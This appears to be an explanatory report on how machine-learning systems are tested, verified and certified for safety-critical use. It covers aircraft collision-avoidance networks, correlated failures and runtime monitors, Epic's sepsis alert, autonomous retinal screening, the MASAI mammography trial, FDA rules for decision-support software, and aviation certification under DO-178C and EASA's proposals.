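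The ACAS X simulator was too complicated for the program to control every event directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the program instead chose the starting values for the simulator's random number generators. The search gives engineers specific failures to study, but no failure rate. If it finds no failures, the system may be very safe or the search may have been poor.

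### Proofs about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its advice came from a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers worried about the table's size because certified aircraft computers have limited memory, so they trained a neural network to imitate it.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) compared the network with the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The network took up only 2.4 megabytes and did better on all three probability measures, including the probability of a near collision, but it took 50 times as long to produce its advice. To get advice faster, the developers replaced it with 45 small networks, each with 300 internal units and about 13,000 weights.

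A network accepts any combination of distance, angle and speed, so even 1.5 million encounters leave gaps between the tested points. A formal proof can cover every point in a region. Each unit in these networks either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero. Once the units that output zero are specified, the network reduces to linear formulas that a program can check exactly, but 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that rules out most of these combinations without examining each one. It searches for an input that breaks a stated rule, and if no such input exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

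They checked ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no turn" is never the worst-rated option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the network never advises "no turn" (two rules) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
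| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network advises that or no turn | False for the one network tested |

The last result exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 networks that broke the second rule did so because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable. People had to make that decision because the proof method could show that the networks broke the rule, but not whether the rule was right.

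None of these rules requires the aircraft to miss each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether they would, with the networks giving new advice after each move. They started from collisions and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only positions from which the networks' advice would lead to the collision. If they could trace a collision back to two aircraft more than 11 miles apart, it could happen in a normal encounter.

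They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. This shows that a system can satisfy many proved rules and still fail at its main purpose. It does not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype.

Proof methods have since become much more powerful. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Eight teams had entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, an image network with more than 100 million weights, and vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Ladner and colleagues nevertheless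 call verifying neural networks an open problem. The proof tools can also make mistakes. Because computers round numbers, a result very close to a limit can depend on how a particular machine does the arithmetic.

The greater obstacle to proving a mammography tool correct is that nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are cancer. A developer can prove that slightly changing the brightness of one scan would not change the tool's answer, but that answer might still be wrong.

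### Systems that fail together

Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases would both fail once in a million if their failures were independent. A developer could then test each on a few thousand cases instead of testing the pair on millions. Without independence, the probability that both fail is:

$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here p is the failure rate of each system, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The pair fails about once in 91,000 cases if the correlation is just 0.01, and about once in 1,700 if it is 0.6, which is little better than one system alone.

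In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams of programmers make different mistakes, as engineers had long hoped, by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that later experiments agreed.

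If two versions of very reliable software never fail together during a test, that does not establish that their failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the pair was a thousand times safer than it was.

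Neural networks also tend to make errors on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and photographs of animals and vehicles. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data lowered it, but giving them different designs made almost no difference. In the most varied pair for letters, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. At the measured correlation, both would be wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

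These networks were far less accurate than a safety system would be, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Some images were probably hard for any network, as a very faint tumour might be. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Images from different viewpoints helped more, though not enough to make the errors independent. Proving that two systems have a low enough correlation also takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, so a developer without that data can only assume independence.

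### Monitors and simpler backups

A backup can do a different job from the main system. In one common design for driverless cars, a learned system proposes each move and a separate monitor checks whether it is safe. If the move is unsafe, a simpler backup system takes over and stops the car. Engineers may be able to build the monitor and the backup without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods.

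The monitor still has to detect danger. If its only data on pedestrians comes from the network that has just missed one, it will approve the move. A monitor with its own radar has a better chance of detecting the pedestrian, but heavy rain may affect both that radar and the main system's sensors. An update to the main system can also introduce new kinds of error, so the monitor's earlier record may no longer apply.

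Switching to the backup has its own risks. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but it is unsafe right after a freeway entrance ramp, as in the Waymo crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Too many false alarms would therefore be dangerous. False alarms are also hard to count. When a monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, nobody can observe whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Engineers have to simulate it, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is right.

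### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a network that recognises stop signs in Germany. The network may miss no more than 0.2% of signs without giving a warning, and the developer has to show this with 99.99% confidence.

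If the car never left Germany, the developer could test the network on 100,000 representative images of stop signs and accept it if it missed fewer than 149. But some cars will cross into France, where nobody has tested the network. Kläs and colleagues assume that driving in France accounts for 0.05% of use and, to be cautious, that the network always fails there. That leaves an allowance of about 0.15% for missed signs in Germany. If a monitor gave a warning for half of those misses, the network could miss twice as many and still meet the target.

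This makes each assumption visible, but the final figure can look more certain than it is. The 99.99% confidence comes from counting missed signs in the test, whereas the 0.05% is partly an expert's estimate. If the cars spent 0.2% of their time abroad, that alone would use up the whole allowance, even if the network missed no German signs.

An acceptable average reliability can hide poor performance in some conditions, such as heavy rain. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore proposes estimating reliability separately for each kind of situation. Developers can collect some of the evidence by running a network in "shadow mode", in which it processes real traffic but does not control the car.

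Herd and colleagues note that current safety cases combine figures for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. A reader therefore has to check whether several pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. If a developer uses one simulator to justify a prior belief, estimate the rate of rare failures and test the monitor, the case appears to have three independent pieces of evidence, but a single flaw in the simulator would weaken them all.

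Developers also write safety cases for systems they want to use. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a cycle of improving the system and gathering evidence until the argument for its safety is convincing enough. This is sensible if each round makes the system safer, but developers who keep repeating the same tests or revising their assumptions may eventually produce a convincing argument for a system that has hardly improved. Burton expects that, for many uses, developers won't be able to make a convincing argument unless they limit what the system does or where it operates.

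## How medical AI is tested and authorised

Medicine relies on tests far more than on proofs to judge AI tools. The tests range from running a tool on stored scans for an afternoon to trials that follow a hundred thousand women for two years. The more demanding tests find problems that the simpler ones cannot, but many tools reach patients without undergoing them.

### From stored scans to randomised trials

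The easiest test to run uses held-out data. A developer sets some scans aside before training and runs the finished tool on them. A good score shows that the tool has done more than memorise its training examples. But the scans come from the same hospitals and machines as the training data, so a fracture tool that had learned to recognise portable X-ray machines instead of fractures would pass.

Testing the tool at other hospitals could expose that mistake, because their machines and patients differ. It also gives a separate score for each hospital, and the spread of those scores shows how far to trust the average. But these tests usually still rely on old records, which may contain results that arrived too late for a live tool to use.

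In silent running, a hospital connects the tool to its live data but hides the output from staff. This shows whether the tool works when results are missing or late. Because the output is hidden, it cannot change anyone's treatment, so the hospital can fairly check the predictions against what happens to patients. For the same reason, silent running cannot show how doctors would use the tool.

A prospective accuracy study enrols new patients under a plan fixed in advance and gives all of them a trusted reference test. Researchers can then find cases that ordinary care would have missed, and they cannot choose a threshold afterwards to make the tool look better. This measures only the tool's accuracy. To find out whether patients do better, researchers have to run a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to care with or without the tool. The trial measures the combined effect of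 the doctor and the tool, including any over-reliance on the tool. But trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time one ends.

### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which a doctor could in principle read, but Epic kept it proprietary.

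Later tests by outside groups had poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the alerts gave staff no new information.

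Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version sent the alerts, while the old one scored the same patients without sending any. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

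To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

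A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, possibly far fewer. At every site, most alerts were false. In the cases the model caught, it typically alerted staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, which could be early enough to help.

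The last row of the table makes the 60% look better than it is. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that time. At Michigan, the model therefore warned about at most 42% of all cases. Staff may have recognised many of the excluded cases without help, since those patients were already ill when they arrived.

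The comparison may also slightly favour the new version, because only its alerts reached staff. The researchers counted patients as septic only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch.

Wong and colleagues had no comparison group without alerts, so their study cannot show whether the alerts saved lives, or whether false alarms harmed other patients by drawing nurses away from them. The study was also too small to judge how well the model worked for some groups of patients. MetroHealth had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 45%.

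By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Retinal screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can lead to blindness. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks for the condition in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic and gives a result on the spot, without a specialist looking at the images. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. It decides which patients need to see a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

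The FDA relied on a prospective study of 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. An independent centre judged whether each person had more than mild disease. Its experts used wider, stereoscopic photographs and a second kind of scan, so they could see disease that the tool's own photographs might not show. The researchers had set targets beforehand:

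| | Target | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system met both targets, but the range for sensitivity extends below 85%, so its true sensitivity could be below target. It missed about 25 of the 198 people with the disease. At these rates, about one in 24 of the people it cleared had more than mild retinopathy.

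The study was too small to rule out rare harms. By the 3/n rule, a harm that happened to none of the 900 could still affect up to one person in 300. The researchers also measured accuracy, not what later happened to people's sight. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed problems that IDx-DR is not designed to detect, such as a tumour. But many people with diabetes never get that examination, and without IDx-DR they might not be tested at all.

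Retinal screening remains the best-documented autonomous use of medical AI, and other companies have since produced similar evidence. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that makes AEYE-DS, report three prospective studies of the system with more than 1,200 patients in total. As with IDx-DR, the studies compared the system with expert graders and did not test whether it prevented blindness.

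### A trial of 100,000 women

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with an AI tool called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the tool's marks.

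The main danger was that a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss a cancer that a second would have caught. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which screening does not find and which come to light before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

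| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. Because the difference could be due to chance, the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

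The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner could help those women. The trial counted all of these cancers as successes, but some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

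Even a trial this large cannot rule out harm. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the result is consistent with AI causing up to 28 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The trial could also have missed a rare weakness in the tool. If the tool delayed diagnosis of an unusual kind of tumour in five of every 100,000 women screened, the AI group would have had two or three such cases, far too few to notice. The trial also does not show whether fewer women died of breast cancer, which would take many more years to establish.

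The study is still much stronger evidence than an accuracy study, because it measured what happened when radiologists used the tool. The result applies most directly to programmes like Sweden's. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for the tool to save.

### When software escapes device regulation

American developers need to show evidence like this to the FDA only if their software counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, it has to meet four conditions:

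- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

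An image-reading tool fails the first condition no matter how well it explains its results. For software that works from a patient's notes, the outcome often depends on the fourth condition.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it with small corrections on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the conditions in other ways. For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what patient information it uses, how it was built and tested, and what data and studies it is based on. The software should also show how its logic applied to the patient and point out any missing information.

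Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this condition, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the reasons. The guidance adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, and cites one conference paper from 2004 as evidence. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it lists its reasons. A tool that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking and blood results can be exempt from regulation, but it is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

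That limit depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the reasons, not on a fixed number of hours. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 briefing for industry, explains that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still qualify, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

The January guidance also relaxed enforcement of the third condition. Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options still fails this condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover software that gives a single risk score or recommends one antibiotic.

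### Why a reviewable tool may need no proof of accuracy

In one of the guidance's examples, a tool reads a patient's notes and latest mammogram report, then suggests options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool counts as a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it uses, how independent its test data were from its training data, or which factors most influenced its suggestions.

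If the developer disclosed all this, the tool would meet the fourth condition. It could then go on sale without the FDA checking its accuracy, even though it would make the same mistakes as before. The guidance recommends that developers describe their test results to clinicians, but it sets no minimum score. A more accurate but opaque version would still need FDA review.

The law relies on the clinician to catch the software's errors. This is reasonable for a drug-interaction warning, because she can look up the interaction. It is less reasonable for a ranking of chemotherapy drugs based on dozens of studies, which the guidance also gives as an example of software that can qualify. She may have time to read the reasons for the ranking but be unable to tell whether they are right. In several of the experiments described earlier, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

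Language models may also qualify, according to the FDA briefing, if they sufficiently enable a clinician to review the basis for their recommendations. They are very good at producing reasons, whether or not those reasons are faithful. A developer could test whether clinicians catch a model's mistakes by planting some and counting how many they notice. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test usability, but the FDA said at the briefing that it had no specific recommendations for these tests.

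### What clearance requires

The FDA does not always require a trial before it authorises a device. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices. A new kind of device with lower risk can take the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did, and its maker must show independently that it is safe and effective. Most AI devices take a third route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. A maker may be able to rely on stored scans, and the older device may also have had little testing.

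*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them and showed that 218 had none. The documents lacked this information for the other 180.

Trials that measure benefits to patients are much rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered trials. Just three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Most of the rest measured accuracy or another indirect outcome.

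The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's pages, which could easily omit studies not run by the manufacturer. Their count includes no trial confined to one country outside the United States, so it appears to have missed MASAI, although the FDA has cleared Transpara. Even if they missed several more, the great majority of these devices have no trial showing that patients benefit.

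This weakens the contrast between reviewable and opaque software. Developers have to supply evidence for an opaque tool that they don't for a reviewable one, but that evidence may be only a good score on old scans. The autonomous retinal systems had to meet a higher standard than many tools that only advise a doctor. That is reasonable if doctors reliably catch the tools' mistakes, but few developers of advisory tools have had to show that they do.

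### Approving updates in advance

A clearance applies to one version of a tool, but developers want to keep improving theirs. Since 2022, American law has let a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

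A plan for a mammography tool might let the company retrain it on images from a new X-ray machine if sensitivity stays above 90% and specificity above 96% on a set of test images. This avoids a long wait for each improvement, but the safeguard weakens if the company uses the same test images to choose among many versions.

Because of updates, the version of a tool in use may also differ from the one tested in a trial. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The update therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but not those they miss. These results are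 reassuring about the update's safety, but nobody has repeated the trial with the new version.

Some changes to a medical AI system have to be tested on new patients. The makers of IDx-DR adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera. This camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, and its photographs have less contrast and a narrower view. The company could not tell from old photographs how well this would work, so it ran another prospective study at eight clinics in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The FDA advised on the study's design and on which outcomes to measure.

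### Recalls

When a device on the market has a fault, its maker may recall it to correct or withdraw it. Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. This suggests that more testing before clearance could have caught some of the faults.

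Devices without clinical testing had more recalls. Lee and colleagues put their odds of a recall at 2.8 times those of other devices, after allowing for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern:

| Study of clinical performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

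Part of this difference may be due to hardware rather than testing. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. Both estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no real difference. The earlier study did not adjust for hardware, which could explain why it found a stronger link.

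Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. A tool that misses one cancer in five may never be recalled if hospitals do not compare its outputs with later diagnoses.

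## How aviation certifies software, and what changes with machine learning

Aviation authorities control how companies specify, write and check flight software before it carries anyone. They cannot wait for failures the way a medical trial does, because unproven software would endanger passengers, and no practical test could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### From hazards to software levels

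Engineers start with what an aircraft has to do. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and rank the result by severity. On large airliners, each rank has a probability target and a matching software level:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
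| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a dangerously overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The billion comes from a rough calculation. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

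$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

For hardware such as pumps, engineers can use the parts' failure rates to estimate whether a design meets its target. Software does not wear out, and two computers running the same program will produce the same error given the same input. Engineers therefore leave software out of the calculation and assign it a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to. The level determines how much checking the software needs.

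### What each level requires

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, dates from 2011. It sets 26 objectives for level D, 62 for level C, 69 for level B and 71 for level A. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

At level C and above, developers break the software's requirements into smaller ones until each corresponds to a short piece of code. They record the links between requirements and code in both directions, so a reviewer can find unimplemented requirements or code that no requirement calls for. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run.

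Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". At level C, the tests have to run every statement. One test with both conditions true does that, and the program passes. At level B, the tests also have to make every decision come out both true and false, so the tester might add a case with both conditions false. The program passes again. At level A, the tests have to show that each condition can change the result by itself. That requires a test with the lever pulled in flight, which exposes the mistake because the program allows reverse thrust.

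Meeting these requirements does not establish a failure rate for the software, and DO-178C does not claim otherwise. The target of one in a billion applies to the catastrophic event, and certification relies on the level A process in place of a software failure rate that nobody can measure. Developers can also use a program's service history as evidence if it ran in similar conditions and someone tracked its faults.

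### Objections and the flight record

The link between the levels and the targets is a matter of judgement. The target for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times stricter than the target for a hazardous one, but level A adds only two objectives to level B, along with stricter tests and more independent checking. No one has shown that these additions make software a hundred times more reliable.

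The process is also much better at finding code that departs from its requirements than at finding bad requirements. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. A faulty unit had sent the flight computers bursts of false data about the angle of the wings to the airflow. The software was meant to filter out such data, but its designers had not allowed for bursts with that timing. The software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also largely did what its specification required.

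The safety record is fairly good evidence for the certification process. Australian investigators knew of no other case in which the A330's design flaw had pitched an aircraft down, though the A330 and the similar A340 had flown more than 28 million hours. Defenders of the process also point out that investigators have not blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that failed to meet its requirements. Airliners became safer as they came to depend on software over the decades, though better engines, training and air traffic control also helped.

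Even 28 million hours is too few to confirm the targets. With one event, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.74 divided by the number of hours, or about one failure per 6 million hours. That is not quite low enough to show that the software met the target for hazardous failures, and it is far from one in a billion. The record also comes from software that people wrote line by line, so it provides little evidence about whether a similar process would work for a trained network.

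### Why a trained network does not fit

Suppose a company wants a camera system that uses a neural network to find the runway during an approach. It can write the requirement "locate the runway from three miles away", but it cannot break that down into smaller requirements that each match a few lines of code. The network's behaviour depends on weights learned from training images, and no engineer can match those weights to individual requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as a break with the way aviation has always built software.

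The code that runs the network may be correct. It is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to zero, and a reviewer could check it in an afternoon. If the network mistakes a motorway for a runway, the fault is in the weights. Measuring which code the tests have run doesn't help find that fault, because almost any image runs all of the code. Some sums will be positive and others negative, so the image exercises both branches of the only decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

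Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller computer in the aircraft. If the conversion rounds the weights, a few outputs may change, and testing the original network will not show which ones.

Nobody can work out beforehand what answer a network will give for every image the camera might capture. People sometimes describe this problem as randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page about the European standards body's AI working group, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI software. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, and they are right about a fixed network, which should give the same answer for the same image on the same computer.

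### Europe's proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal classifies AI by how much authority it has. The table combines descriptions from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* and 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone publication's summary of the proposal:

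| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person sees | Enhanced weather radar |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggesting a better route |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically under a person's direction | Adjusting the autopilot |
| 2B | Works with a person on shared tasks, under supervision | Handling several air traffic control tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Outside the proposal |
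| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Outside the proposal |

A system's level of authority doesn't determine how much harm it can cause. A level 1A display makes no decisions, but it could contribute to a crash if it showed clear air where there was a mountain. The proposal therefore also ranks hazards, from H1 for deaths to H5 for no effect, and uses the ranking to set how much assurance a system needs.

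It excludes systems that could cause a catastrophe and systems that keep learning in service. Accounts differ on what else it excludes. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing to allow machine learning in any component that needs level A or B. The 120magl summary mentions only catastrophic failures and gives assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, which might allow some systems whose failure would be hazardous. Under either account, a network could not be solely responsible for keeping an airliner in the air.

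EASA also does not let a developer relax the requirements for a network just because it is part of a larger system. It is more flexible about software used on the ground. Its September 2026 conference paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This resembles the American exemption for medical software whose reasoning a doctor can review, but it is stricter because it requires the review to take place.

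### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute for tracing requirements to code is called learning assurance. It aims to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has never seen. For the runway camera, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The company defines the operational domain, such as the types of runway, the weather, the position of the sun and the angle of approach.
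2. It collects images that represent the domain, checks their labels, and keeps separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. It trains the network and records which data, settings and software produced each version.
4. It tests the network on the independent images, including difficult and slightly altered ones, and estimates how much worse it might do in service.
5. It converts the network for the aircraft's computer, shows that the conversion has done no harm, and tests the complete system.
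6. It monitors the system in service. Any retraining happens on the ground, and the new version goes through a controlled change process.

A lot depends on the first step. If the company names ten conditions and divides each into five ranges, there are nearly ten million combinations, and most will have no images. The company has to decide which combinations matter, and it may leave out a condition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, objects that EASA makes the domain central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

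The estimate in the fourth step is called a generalisation bound. A simple version applies to a network that has been tested on N independent images drawn from the domain. With 95% confidence:

$$\text{true error rate}\le\text{measured error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

With 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 0.5% supports only the claim that the true rate is at most 1.7%. Shrinking that term to one in 100,000 would take 15 billion images. If the network makes no errors, the 3/n rule still requires 300,000 images. Successive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent images.

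Other bounds rely on the training data and the complexity of the network, but they are often too loose to be useful for large networks. Learning assurance can therefore support a claim about ordinary errors, and the rest of the aircraft must tolerate them. For instance, a conventional monitor might reject a runway position that disagrees with satellite navigation.

Aviation regulators approve conventional software without making any claim about its failure rate, but they cannot approve a neural network without measuring how often it is wrong.

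### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA separates the explanations that engineers and authorities need from those that pilots and controllers need. An engineer investigating why a camera system failed to detect a runway has weeks to study heat maps, repeated tests and recorded flight data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures when nobody can fully understand a neural network's logic.

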